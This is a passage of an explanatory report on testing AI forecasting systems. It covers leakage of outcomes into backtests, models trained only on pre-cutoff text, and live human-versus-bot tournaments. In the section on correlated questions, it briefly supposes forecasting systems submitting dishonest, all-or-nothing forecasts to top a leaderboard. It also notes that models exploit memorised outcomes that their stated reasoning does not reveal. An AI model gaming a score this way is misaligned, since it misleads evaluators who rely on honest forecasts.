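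Search engines are another source of leakage. Forecasting systems usually search the web, and testers try to restrict them to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this works on 393 questions, with about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, Google's date filter let through at least one page with major later information, and for 41%, it let through at least one that gave away the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles was itself harmless, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

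The leaks improved scores greatly. On 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, a model using only clean pages averaged a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.11. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead, though they didn't test this. Even then, a modern search engine may rank old pages by what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

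Testers can avoid the memory problem by using only events from after the training cutoff, but published cutoff dates are unreliable. Developers publish them to warn users about outdated answers, and a model's training data may include some later information. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on November 15. They concede that this may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed such a meeting in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, but developers now release models so often that few events occur between a release and the test.

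When too few events have occurred since a model's training data ends, testers often use earlier events and instruct the model to ignore information from after a chosen date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 477 questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Without it, the models did far better on questions whose outcomes could have been in their training data than on later questions. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily.

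The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended past those events, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended before them. The two models scored about the same on questions that neither could have learned about, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

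### Checking the date of every claim

A tester can look for later information in a model's reasoning instead of telling the model to ignore it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents TimeSPEC, a system that does this automatically. The model first searches for older pages and drafts a forecast with its reasons. TimeSPEC splits those reasons into single claims, checks when each became public and discards any that are too recent. The model then searches for replacements, which go through the same check, and makes its final forecast from the claims that passed.

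To measure leakage, the researchers estimate how strongly each claim influences the forecast by adding it to different combinations of the other claims. They calculate what share of the total influence comes from claims that nobody could have known at the time. On 1,942 old forecasting questions, the leaked share with ordinary date-filtered search was 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7% for three models. TimeSPEC reduced these shares to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%, and the models' Brier scores worsened by at most 0.015.

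The loss of accuracy was greater where the outcome depended on surprises. In one task, the model had to rank five companies from the same sector by their share returns over six months from December 1, 2019, just before the pandemic. In others, it had to predict the salaries in new basketball contracts and the outcomes of US Supreme Court cases. The highest possible score in the table is 1, and random rankings of the shares would average 0.5.

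| Task | Leaked share, search only | Leaked share, TimeSPEC | Performance, search only | Performance, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns | 73.3% | 12.2% | 0.724 | 0.613 |
| Basketball salaries | 61.7% | 12.8% | 0.889 | 0.695 |
| Supreme Court cases | 32.5% | 5.9% | 0.835 | 0.818 |

Court decisions rest largely on old precedents, so the model hardly needed the leaked information. In the share task, it lost about half of its advantage over random ranking without that information. A bet on a new market probably resembles the share task more than the court cases.

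However, TimeSPEC can check only claims that appear in the reasoning. Li and colleagues found that 98.8% of the explanations from models specially trained in reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet these models benefited more from later knowledge than the others did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks leaked information without removing it from the model's memory. The model that writes the final forecast still has that memory, so some of its remaining success on pandemic-era shares may come from hindsight. TimeSPEC is therefore a good defense against leaks from web pages, but it can't guarantee a forecast free of hindsight.

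### Correcting the score for leakage

Testers who can't remove all the leakage may still be able to estimate how much it improved the score. Many try to detect leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorized the outcomes. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale, because their background knowledge was more current for the months just after their cutoff.

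Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of backtest scores can separate such legitimate knowledge from leakage without some outside reference. They also give a formula for the effect of leakage on a single question. If the model's honest forecast would have had a Brier score of b, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome, the score improves by

b × w × (2 − w)

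Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would have given a merger a 30% chance of success, and the merger succeeded. The model's Brier score would be 0.49, where 0 is perfect. If a faint memory of the outcome raised the forecast to 65%, halfway to certainty, the score would fall to about 0.12. That is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would bring. Had the forecast without leakage been 90%, the score would already have been 0.01, leaving almost no room for improvement. Leakage therefore distorts scores most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it thoroughly.

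Testers can use an accurate training cutoff as the outside reference. Without memorized outcomes, a model's error should rise gradually as events get further from its training data, so a sudden rise at the cutoff suggests that the model was recalling earlier outcomes. Alternatively, testers can use a second model that can't have learned the outcomes but whose background knowledge ages in the same way. If the first model's advantage on older questions exceeds the second's, the difference estimates the leakage. Testers add this estimate to the first model's Brier score, so a measured score of 0.12 with an estimated leakage of 0.05 becomes 0.17.

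The researchers tested these methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on documents about real forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy that saw the outcomes gained no advantage on questions without planted documents. A single document about a question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth.

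The method that looks for a jump at the cutoff detected the planted leak, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average effect of 0.024. The planted documents had also made the model's forecasts for later questions worse, which enlarged the jump. Zhang and Stadie therefore warn against using the jump alone to correct a whole backtest.

Among models in real use, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its cutoff. A separate comparison of five models with a matched second model found no significant leakage, but the smallest effect it could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. In the earlier example of 100 mergers, the useful adviser's score of 0.17 and the useless adviser's 0.21 differ by only 0.04, so a backtest could pass this check and still contain enough leakage to make a useless adviser look useful.

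### Why famous decisions make the weakest test

Well-known cases are the weakest kind of backtest for an AI system because someone has already collected the facts and everyone knows how the story ended. The same features make these cases convenient. The directors of the pump firm might be tempted to use a business-school case, such as AOL's merger with Time Warner in 2000, and a foreign ministry might use the Cuban missile crisis.

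A model's training text probably contains the outcome of a famous decision many times, along with decades of commentary on who was wrong and why. Leakage helps a model most when the outcome was surprising and thoroughly covered, and many decisions became famous because they ended surprisingly. In experiments by Li and colleagues, instructions to ignore later events worked worst for geopolitics. They worked better for ordinary business questions, but that is little reassurance for backtests on celebrated mergers, which receive as much coverage as elections.

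The case material is also written with hindsight. Its author chose an instructive decision and emphasized the facts that turned out to matter, much as the question about the Detroit street included details that only a later news report could supply. Even the financial figures may differ from those available at the time. Paleka and colleagues note that in 2002 Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer contain the original numbers. A system that used the revised accounts to advise against investing in Enron would have had evidence that investors lacked.

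A tester also has no independent answer to score against. Nobody knows how AOL would have fared without the merger, so the tester would probably compare the system's recommendation with the accepted view of the case. That view is in the model's training data, so the model could get full marks by repeating it.

### Disguised, obscure and internal cases

Testers can disguise a case by removing names, places and dates, but they have to check that the disguise works. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a simple check in which a language model reads the disguised text and tries to name the company, its industry and the date. *VCBench* (2025), which tests predictions of start-up success, applies a similar check to profiles of company founders. After repeated changes to the profiles, a model with web search identified about 80% fewer founders than before, and one without it identified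 92% fewer.

That is a large improvement, but some founders remained recognizable. Strategic cases are also harder to disguise than short profiles, because the details that identify a merger are often the ones that matter to the decision. The system can't give sensible advice without the rival's size, the state of the industry and the reason for the sale, but it may recognize the deal if the tester includes them. It might also benefit from a partial memory of the deal even if it can't name the companies.

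Obscure decisions, such as a small manufacturer's purchase of a regional supplier, need less disguise. Zhang and Stadie expect leakage to disappear where the training text barely covered an outcome. But it may be hard to find out what the buyer knew at the time or how the purchase turned out, and skill at small, routine acquisitions may not carry over to a decision that could ruin the firm.

The pump firm's best material is probably in its own archive. If it has considered 40 acquisitions and new markets over 15 years, it has dated board papers that are unlikely to be in any model's training data, and accounts that show what happened to the proposals it approved. To keep hindsight out, someone should take every proposal from the minutes, not just the ones people remember, and use the papers exactly as the board received them. The firm should also make sure the AI provider won't train future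 models on the papers, or the firm may be able to use them only once.

Internal cases still leak some information about later events. A model's training data may not mention a factory that the firm considered buying in 2019, but it does cover the pandemic that followed. The directors can check for this with a version of the fake date test, giving the system the same papers with all dates moved into the future and seeing whether its advice changes. If it does, they should suspect that the system relied on information about the period. The small number of cases is harder to fix. Even 40 clear outcomes would be fewer than the 47 needed to distinguish an adviser who is right 70% of the time from a coin flip, and the firm has no outcomes for the purchases it rejected.

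Some researchers test models on events that began after the models' training cutoffs. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) uses 30 Kickstarter fundraising campaigns that were still open when the researchers collected them. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) uses a geopolitical crisis and limits each question to what was known at that point in the crisis. Testing on such recent events prevents most leakage, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes, so they lose most of the time that a backtest is supposed to save. Another option is to train models only on text from before a chosen date.

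A backtest on internal cases can still rule out bad systems. Leakage usually makes a system look better than it is, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. GPT-4 Turbo had twice the Cleveland Fed's error even for months whose inflation figures it could have memorized, which was reason enough not to rely on it. The pump firm's directors can reject a system within a week if it gives bad advice on old proposals, and good advice gives them a reason to begin a live test.

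## Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date

A language model can't recall an outcome it never read about. Some researchers therefore build point-in-time models, which they train only on text from before a chosen cutoff, and backtest them on later events. A model with a cutoff far in the past is called a "vintage" model. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans gave these models their name and proposed using them to test forecasting methods.

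Evans's example is a model with a cutoff in 2019. Developers can try to improve a language model's forecasting by giving it a search tool, having it reason step by step or training it further, but they need years of outcomes to learn which of these works. With a 2019 cutoff, they could test each method immediately against the years that have already passed. Evans is more interested in how well the model would predict the following months of the pandemic once evidence started to come in, when human forecasters often went wrong, than in whether it would foresee the pandemic itself.

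### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, the cutoff before which works are out of copyright in the United States.

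As an early test of how well talkie anticipates the future, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how surprising each was to the model. A language model gives a probability to any piece of text. The surprise, in bits per byte, is

−log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

Bits per byte is the logarithmic score from the first section divided by the length of the text in bytes, so lower is better. A byte is roughly one letter in English, so a model that scores one bit per byte gives the actual next letter a probability of one half on average.

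The model's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The model may predict the near future better than the distant future, but surprise also depends on how familiar the words are. A sentence about 1962 contains names and terms that hardly anyone used in 1930 and that would surprise even a reader who had foreseen the Cold War. A better test of foresight would compare the probability of a true sentence with that of an equally plausible false one, such as one saying the other side won a war.

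Events after the cutoff would also be more surprising to a model with no foresight. Developers of other point-in-time models look for this rise in surprise to confirm that a model wasn't trained on later text. Talkie's result is therefore decent evidence that its cutoff mostly worked, but weak evidence of how well the model forecasts.

Levine and colleagues plan better forecasting tests and larger models. They hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. The team's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, listed only models with 13 billion parameters in June, and the team's announcement still described the larger model as a plan in September. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used an earlier cutoff in *A Language Model from 1913*, training a model on text from before 1913. Their test of 2,344 events measures the model's knowledge and whether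 that knowledge stops at the cutoff, but not how well the model forecasts.

### What gets into the archive, and what never did

Later information is hard to keep out, even with an old cutoff. An earlier version of talkie clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The current version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from documents with the wrong date, or from a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. The developers wrote a filter to detect anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

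Conventional software makes so many errors transcribing scanned books that a model trained on its transcripts achieves only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcripts with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits.

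*The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026), by two doctoral students in history and one in computer science, criticizes the team for promoting talkie's predictive potential without giving other researchers enough evidence to reproduce any prediction. It also notes that the team hasn't released its training data. This matters for a test of foresight because outsiders can't search the data for text from after 1930.

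Their main complaint is that the corpus consists of printed English texts, mostly by white, male and elite authors, and leaves out handwritten sources and other languages. Talkie gives racist and sexist answers, and a casual user may mistake them for what everyone believed in 1930. Farr says she raised questions about the corpus with two of the developers five months before the release, and they showed only vague interest. The developers do list a multilingual corpus as a high priority.

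The narrow corpus probably harms forecasts as well. A model trained on London newspapers but few Indian or African writers has little evidence for predicting which colonies will become independent by 1960. If it fails, the tester can't tell whether it reasoned badly or lacked the evidence. Evans argues more generally that people decide what to preserve based on what they later care about, so even a perfectly dated archive reflects some hindsight.

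### Measuring the benefit with share prices

Finance researchers have measured how much a clean cutoff changes a result. Share prices suit this work because they provide thousands of dated outcomes. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models (1.3 billion parameters each) with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They gave the models about 61,000 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 and asked whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the share price. A simulated portfolio then bought the shares with good news and bet against those with bad news.

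In the clean version, the previous year's model judged each year's headlines. In the other, the 2024 model judged all of them, including those from years covered by its training text. Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other families of point-in-time models, PIT and ChronoGPT. The table shows each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its return fluctuates. A higher ratio is better.

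| Model | Without later text | With later text |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, basic version | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT, trained to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| PIT, basic version | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to follow instructions | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, basic version | 0.18 | 0.18 |

For the best DatedGPT model, later text raised the ratio by 14%. Yan and colleagues also found that when the 2024 version was more optimistic about a headline than the clean one, the share tended to do better the next day. A one-standard-deviation increase in this extra optimism was associated with a return 0.264 percentage points higher, almost as large as the 0.283 points for the clean model's own judgments.

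The 2024 model might be better at reading headlines, since it also scores slightly higher on general language tests. Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gain, because the clean PIT models performed about equally well in every year after 2014. The 14% also can't be used to estimate how much leakage would distort a test of strategic advice. A model can often recognize a headline as good news without remembering what happened next, but memory would help much more with a question about how a merger turned out.

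An earlier study shows why it helps to compare models of the same family. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ChronoGPT with ordinary models from other developers. ChronoGPT's Sharpe ratio was 0.95, while the ordinary models' ratios reached 1.76. He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the apparent skill survives without leakage. They call this estimate conservative because ChronoGPT is also a weaker model; one of the ordinary models had trained on about 31 times as much text.

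A weak model's cutoff is also harder to check. He et al. asked each yearly version of ChronoGPT to complete a list of US presidents, and none named a winner from after its cutoff. But the 2016 version gave George W. Bush as the winner of the 2008 election and Martin Luther King as the winner in 2016. A model that makes such errors might fail to name later presidents even if text from after its cutoff had leaked into its training data.

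### Later information in the search tool

A point-in-time model can still get hindsight from a search tool that ranks old pages by what became important later, as in the search for "wuhan". Many search tools use an encoder, a separate model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, to find passages similar in meaning to the query. If the encoder was trained on text from after the cutoff date, the tool may be better at finding the passages that turned out to matter.

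Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, measured the effect of later training text using 412,248 calls in which company executives answered analysts' questions. He trained encoders with yearly cutoffs from 2010 to 2024 and tested how well they matched questions to answers in calls outside their training data. When he updated one encoder year by year, later versions did better on earlier calls than the version available at the time. Extra training on calls already in its training data did not produce this gain, so the gain came from the later text. A point-in-time language model also gave better answers when it used passages retrieved by the later encoder.

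The leak didn't appear in every test. When Brini trained encoders from scratch for each year on the same amount of text, a later cutoff gave no net gain. Encoders with later cutoffs also didn't improve forecasts of share returns, from the next day to the next quarter. A tester who asks only for return forecasts can probably worry less about the encoder's cutoff. But a tester who asks a system to find weak points in a takeover target's statements should use an encoder with the same cutoff as the model.

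Companies have begun to sell dated archives for this kind of work. Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026) describes a start-up whose first product gives AI agents almost 30 years of archived web pages so they can practice forecasting past events. Such an archive keeps later pages out of an agent's search results, but it doesn't remove what an ordinary model learned from later pages during training.

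### The tested model and the deployed model

The models that researchers can test without leakage are much weaker than those an organization would use. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues built the PIT models to narrow this gap (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, 2026). The largest has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. They conclude that eliminating leakage reduces performance very little, and that the remaining gap is mostly due to scale.

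Their own results are less encouraging. On seven tests of common sense and language comprehension, the largest PIT model averages 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. Gemma-3-1B, with about a quarter of the parameters, averages 58.5%. Both Gemma models are small, publicly downloadable and far less capable than the leading systems. The PIT models can also process only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, so the pump firm's directors couldn't give one a full board paper.

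The weakness may matter most when a model has to write its own answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write answers. Giving strategic advice is much closer to writing an answer than to assigning probabilities to existing ones.

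A good or bad score for a point-in-time model therefore doesn't carry over to the system that the directors want to use. Polay and colleagues criticize the talkie team for assuming that if a vintage model could predict its future, modern models could predict ours. A finding about a method may carry over, and testing methods was Evans's original aim. For example, the directors could have a model argue for and against each acquisition before it gives a probability, and compare this with asking for the probability directly. If arguing both sides improved the forecasts of several point-in-time models, and helped larger models more, it would be reasonable to try it with a leading system.

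But a method that helps one model can harm another. In the table of Sharpe ratios, DatedGPT scores 0.78 in its basic version and 3.20 when trained to follow instructions, while PIT scores 3.37 in its basic version and 0.86 after the same kind of training. The two groups used different training material, and when Yan and colleagues trained PIT on their own, its average on general tests rose by about a tenth. So the details of a method matter as well as the general idea. A debate might also fail in a small model only because the model can't follow an argument that long, which would be no reason to reject debate for a stronger model.

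An old test period is also a problem, because a method that works for events of the 1930s may not work for a merger in 2027. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares 19 open models on 12 sets of dated material and finds that recent evaluations predict a model's near-future performance better than older ones. Testers who want to learn about current decisions should therefore choose the latest cutoff that still leaves enough outcomes to score.

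### A leading model with an old cutoff

One way to close the gap would be to train a model of the largest size with an old cutoff, but this would cost far more than training a small one. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI, which would cost about $4,000 to rent at $2 an hour. When the newest models dated from 2024, Evans estimated that a state-of-the-art model cost upwards of $200 million, and he expected the next generation to cost more.

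Lack of text is a bigger problem for very old cutoffs. Evans estimates that a leading model might need 50 trillion words, roughly 200 times what talkie had. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Evans suggests having a model paraphrase old text many times to produce more training data. The paraphrasing model would need the same cutoff to avoid leaking later information.

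With a cutoff around 2020, most of the valuable text is still available for training, and developers might not have to pay for a whole extra model. Evans proposes that they train on documents in chronological order and save a copy of the model when they reach 2021. They would then train one copy again on the older text to make the test model, and continue training the other on text up to the present to make the product. Kelly and colleagues already save yearly copies from a single chronological run, though at a much smaller scale. Evans warns that training in chronological order might make both models slightly worse.

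The two copies would be closely related, so testing the older one would give better evidence about the product than testing any of today's point-in-time models. The DatedGPT models offer some support for this at small scale, since those with different cutoffs perform similarly on general tests. The product would still have been trained on several more years of text, and its developer might have handled later stages of training differently, so the directors would need to check it on new questions.

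With such a model, testers could score five-year forecasts without waiting five years, which neither the Canadian intelligence unit nor a new live test can do. They could also use hundreds of documented mergers instead of the pump firm's 20 decisions. However, the pandemic affected many of those mergers at once, and nobody would know how the rejected options would have turned out.

The testers would also know how the period turned out. If they tried 50 ways of prompting the model and kept the one with the best score, they might choose one that happens to suit the pandemic years. They can reduce this risk by developing the method on events from 2021 and 2022, writing down the final version, and then scoring it only once on events from later years.

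## Live forecasting tournaments between AI systems and people

In a live forecasting tournament, AI systems and people give probabilities for the same future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. Because the events haven't happened yet, knowledge of the outcomes can't leak into the forecasts and spoil the results, as it does in backtests. An organization can therefore look at scores for leading AI systems instead of small models with old training data. The best of these systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

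### How FutureEval works

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run such tournaments since 2024 under the name FutureEval. The AI entrants are bots, programs that search for news, put the question to one or more language models and submit a forecast automatically. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions about events in the first five months of the year. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later.

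Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions. Metaculus chooses these forecasters for their records on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It drew the 99 at random from each week's upcoming questions, apart from some adjustments to space them out. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots couldn't see.

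Metaculus forms the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the professionals don't answer and taking the top ten. Choosing the ten that did best on the questions both groups answer would reward them for luck on those questions. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

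100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

Suppose the professionals give a merger an 80% chance of approval and the bots give it 60%. If the regulator approves it, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29. If the regulator blocks it, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about +69. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

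| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is estimated from the score and its p-value of 0.935. The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, since the two intervals don't overlap. The further change in summer was too small to distinguish from chance.

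### Why a tie doesn't prove equality

The p-value of 0.935 means that if bots and professionals were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such tournaments. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. A contest with only five questions would give a high p-value for almost any two teams, because five questions are too few to detect most differences.

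Readers therefore need the confidence interval and the number of questions to interpret a statistical tie. The summer interval is consistent with bots giving the actual outcomes anywhere from about 6% less to about 6% more probability than the professionals did. This rules out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but not a modest advantage for either side. Metaculus made the same point about its spring result, which it declined to call a tie.

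To show that two teams are practically equal, an evaluator first has to decide which difference is too small to matter. Suppose it is one point in either direction. In spring 2026, the scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 18 points, so an interval of plus or minus one point would require

(1.96 × 18.2 / 1)² ≈ 1,270 questions

With 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than four years.

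In spring, the professionals were probably better on a typical question, even though the averages were close. They had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would have occurred only about one time in 100.

The gap may also have narrowed partly because of the questions. If both teams forecast 97% on a question, they tie regardless of skill. The scores varied less than half as much from question to question in spring 2026 as in the second quarter of 2025. This could be because the bots had learned to forecast like professionals, or because the questions left less room for disagreement.

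A team of ten bots from different makers earned the near-zero scores. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professional team. Wilson reports that in summer, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The directors of the pump firm would probably buy one system, so they should ask for that system's record.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

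The Forecasting Research Institute runs another live test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have earned outstanding records at forecasting. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which follow fixed templates and ask about series such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from websites where people bet on or forecast events. The superforecasters still led in October 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

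By July 2026, superforecasters no longer clearly outperformed the best AI systems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, including the best one, Cassi AI's (p = 0.41). Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

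This tie is weaker evidence than the one in FutureEval, because the two sides answered different questions. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the ForecastBench superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection is reasonable, because teams beat individuals in the intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

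The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest that anyone can enter. Metaculus (2026) offers $5,000 in prizes for forecasts on a new batch of topical questions each week. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, presented the result as AI beating people at forecasting.

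But a season has only about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part, as the blogger Alexander (2026) pointed out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* before the win. With many entrants and few questions, the winner is probably lucky as well as skilled. The rest of the leaderboard is better evidence. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in late August, and it is less likely that all five were merely lucky. He works with one of the competing AI companies, but he too compares such results to exhibition matches.

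### Copying other people's forecasts

A system can score well in these contests without much judgment if it can look up what people expect. Paleka and colleagues warn that a claim to match human forecasters may be circular, because many test questions come from websites that publish human forecasts of the same events. One question, about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, had been collecting bets and explanations since May 2023.

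ForecastBench gives entrants the market's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated how well an entrant would do by submitting that probability unchanged. The table uses an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the market's probability | 51.5 |
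| ForecastBench's own models, with it | 68.1 |
| Copying the market's probability | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, so most entrants would have done better to copy its forecasts. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did, and Dominus argues that leaving it out is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. If so, the leading system probably adds some judgment to the market's.

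The pump firm can't look up a market's probability that its rival's largest customers will renew their contracts. Without market probabilities, ForecastBench's own models did hardly better than a forecaster who always says 50%, so a good score on public questions can depend heavily on information that a firm won't have for its private ones. These results don't show how much worse Cassi's system would do without market probabilities, because ForecastBench's models lack the search tools and other aids of the leading entries.

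FutureEval hides the professionals' forecasts, which prevents bots from copying them directly, but a bot may still find betting odds on the same event elsewhere. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring only how much the system improves on it. For private questions, the directors could give the AI system their planning staff's forecast instead and check whether its changes make that forecast more accurate.

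### Ten questions that depend on one election

Bold guesses can also win a tournament. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that in September 2024 has to forecast political and economic events of 2025, many of which depend on who wins the US presidential election. Honest forecasts would average over both possible winners, but the system has a better chance of topping the leaderboard if it picks one winner and answers every question as if that result were certain.

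Suppose candidates A and B each have a 50% chance of winning, and a tournament asks ten questions about the following year, such as whether the government will impose a tariff on imported pumps. Each event has a 90% chance of happening if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster says 50% on all ten questions. One gambler assumes A will win and says 90% on all ten, while another assumes B will win and says 10%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are as follows:

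| Forecaster | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 50% on each question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler on A, 90% on each | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Gambler on B, 10% on each | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The honest forecaster has by far the best average, but whichever candidate wins, one of the gamblers will very probably come first. A firm that hired that gambler for coming first would get someone who expects to do worse than a coin flip next time.

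The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but prizes and publicity go to the top of the leaderboard, which can give forecasters a reason to submit something else. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted arranging his answers to maximize his chance of winning. They aren't sure that current AI systems do this. But a biased forecaster can also win without anyone intending it. If hundreds of bots have different biases, the one whose bias happens to match the year's events will finish at the top.

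FutureEval's qualifying questions only partly protect against this, because they come from the same months as the shared questions. A bot that happened to be right about a major event could score better on both sets.

Correlated questions also give less evidence of skill than the same number of independent questions. In the example, the ten questions give about as much evidence about a gambler's skill as one and a half independent questions. Metaculus reduces the weight of some related questions when it ranks the bots, but gives full weight to every question in the comparison with professionals. If some of those 99 questions depended on the same events, the published interval is too narrow.

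Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods with different starting dates, so that no single event dominates the results. A gambler who bets on one side in evenly matched elections has only a 3% chance of being right five times in a row. For the pump firm, a system with decent scores in five seasons is a better choice than one with an excellent score in only one.

### From tournament questions to strategy

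The tournaments are good evidence that leading AI systems can forecast well on short-term public questions written by others. The pump firm has some questions of this kind, such as whether the competition authority will approve a deal by June. It also needs forecasts for its strategy that look several years ahead, on subjects that tournaments may hardly cover.

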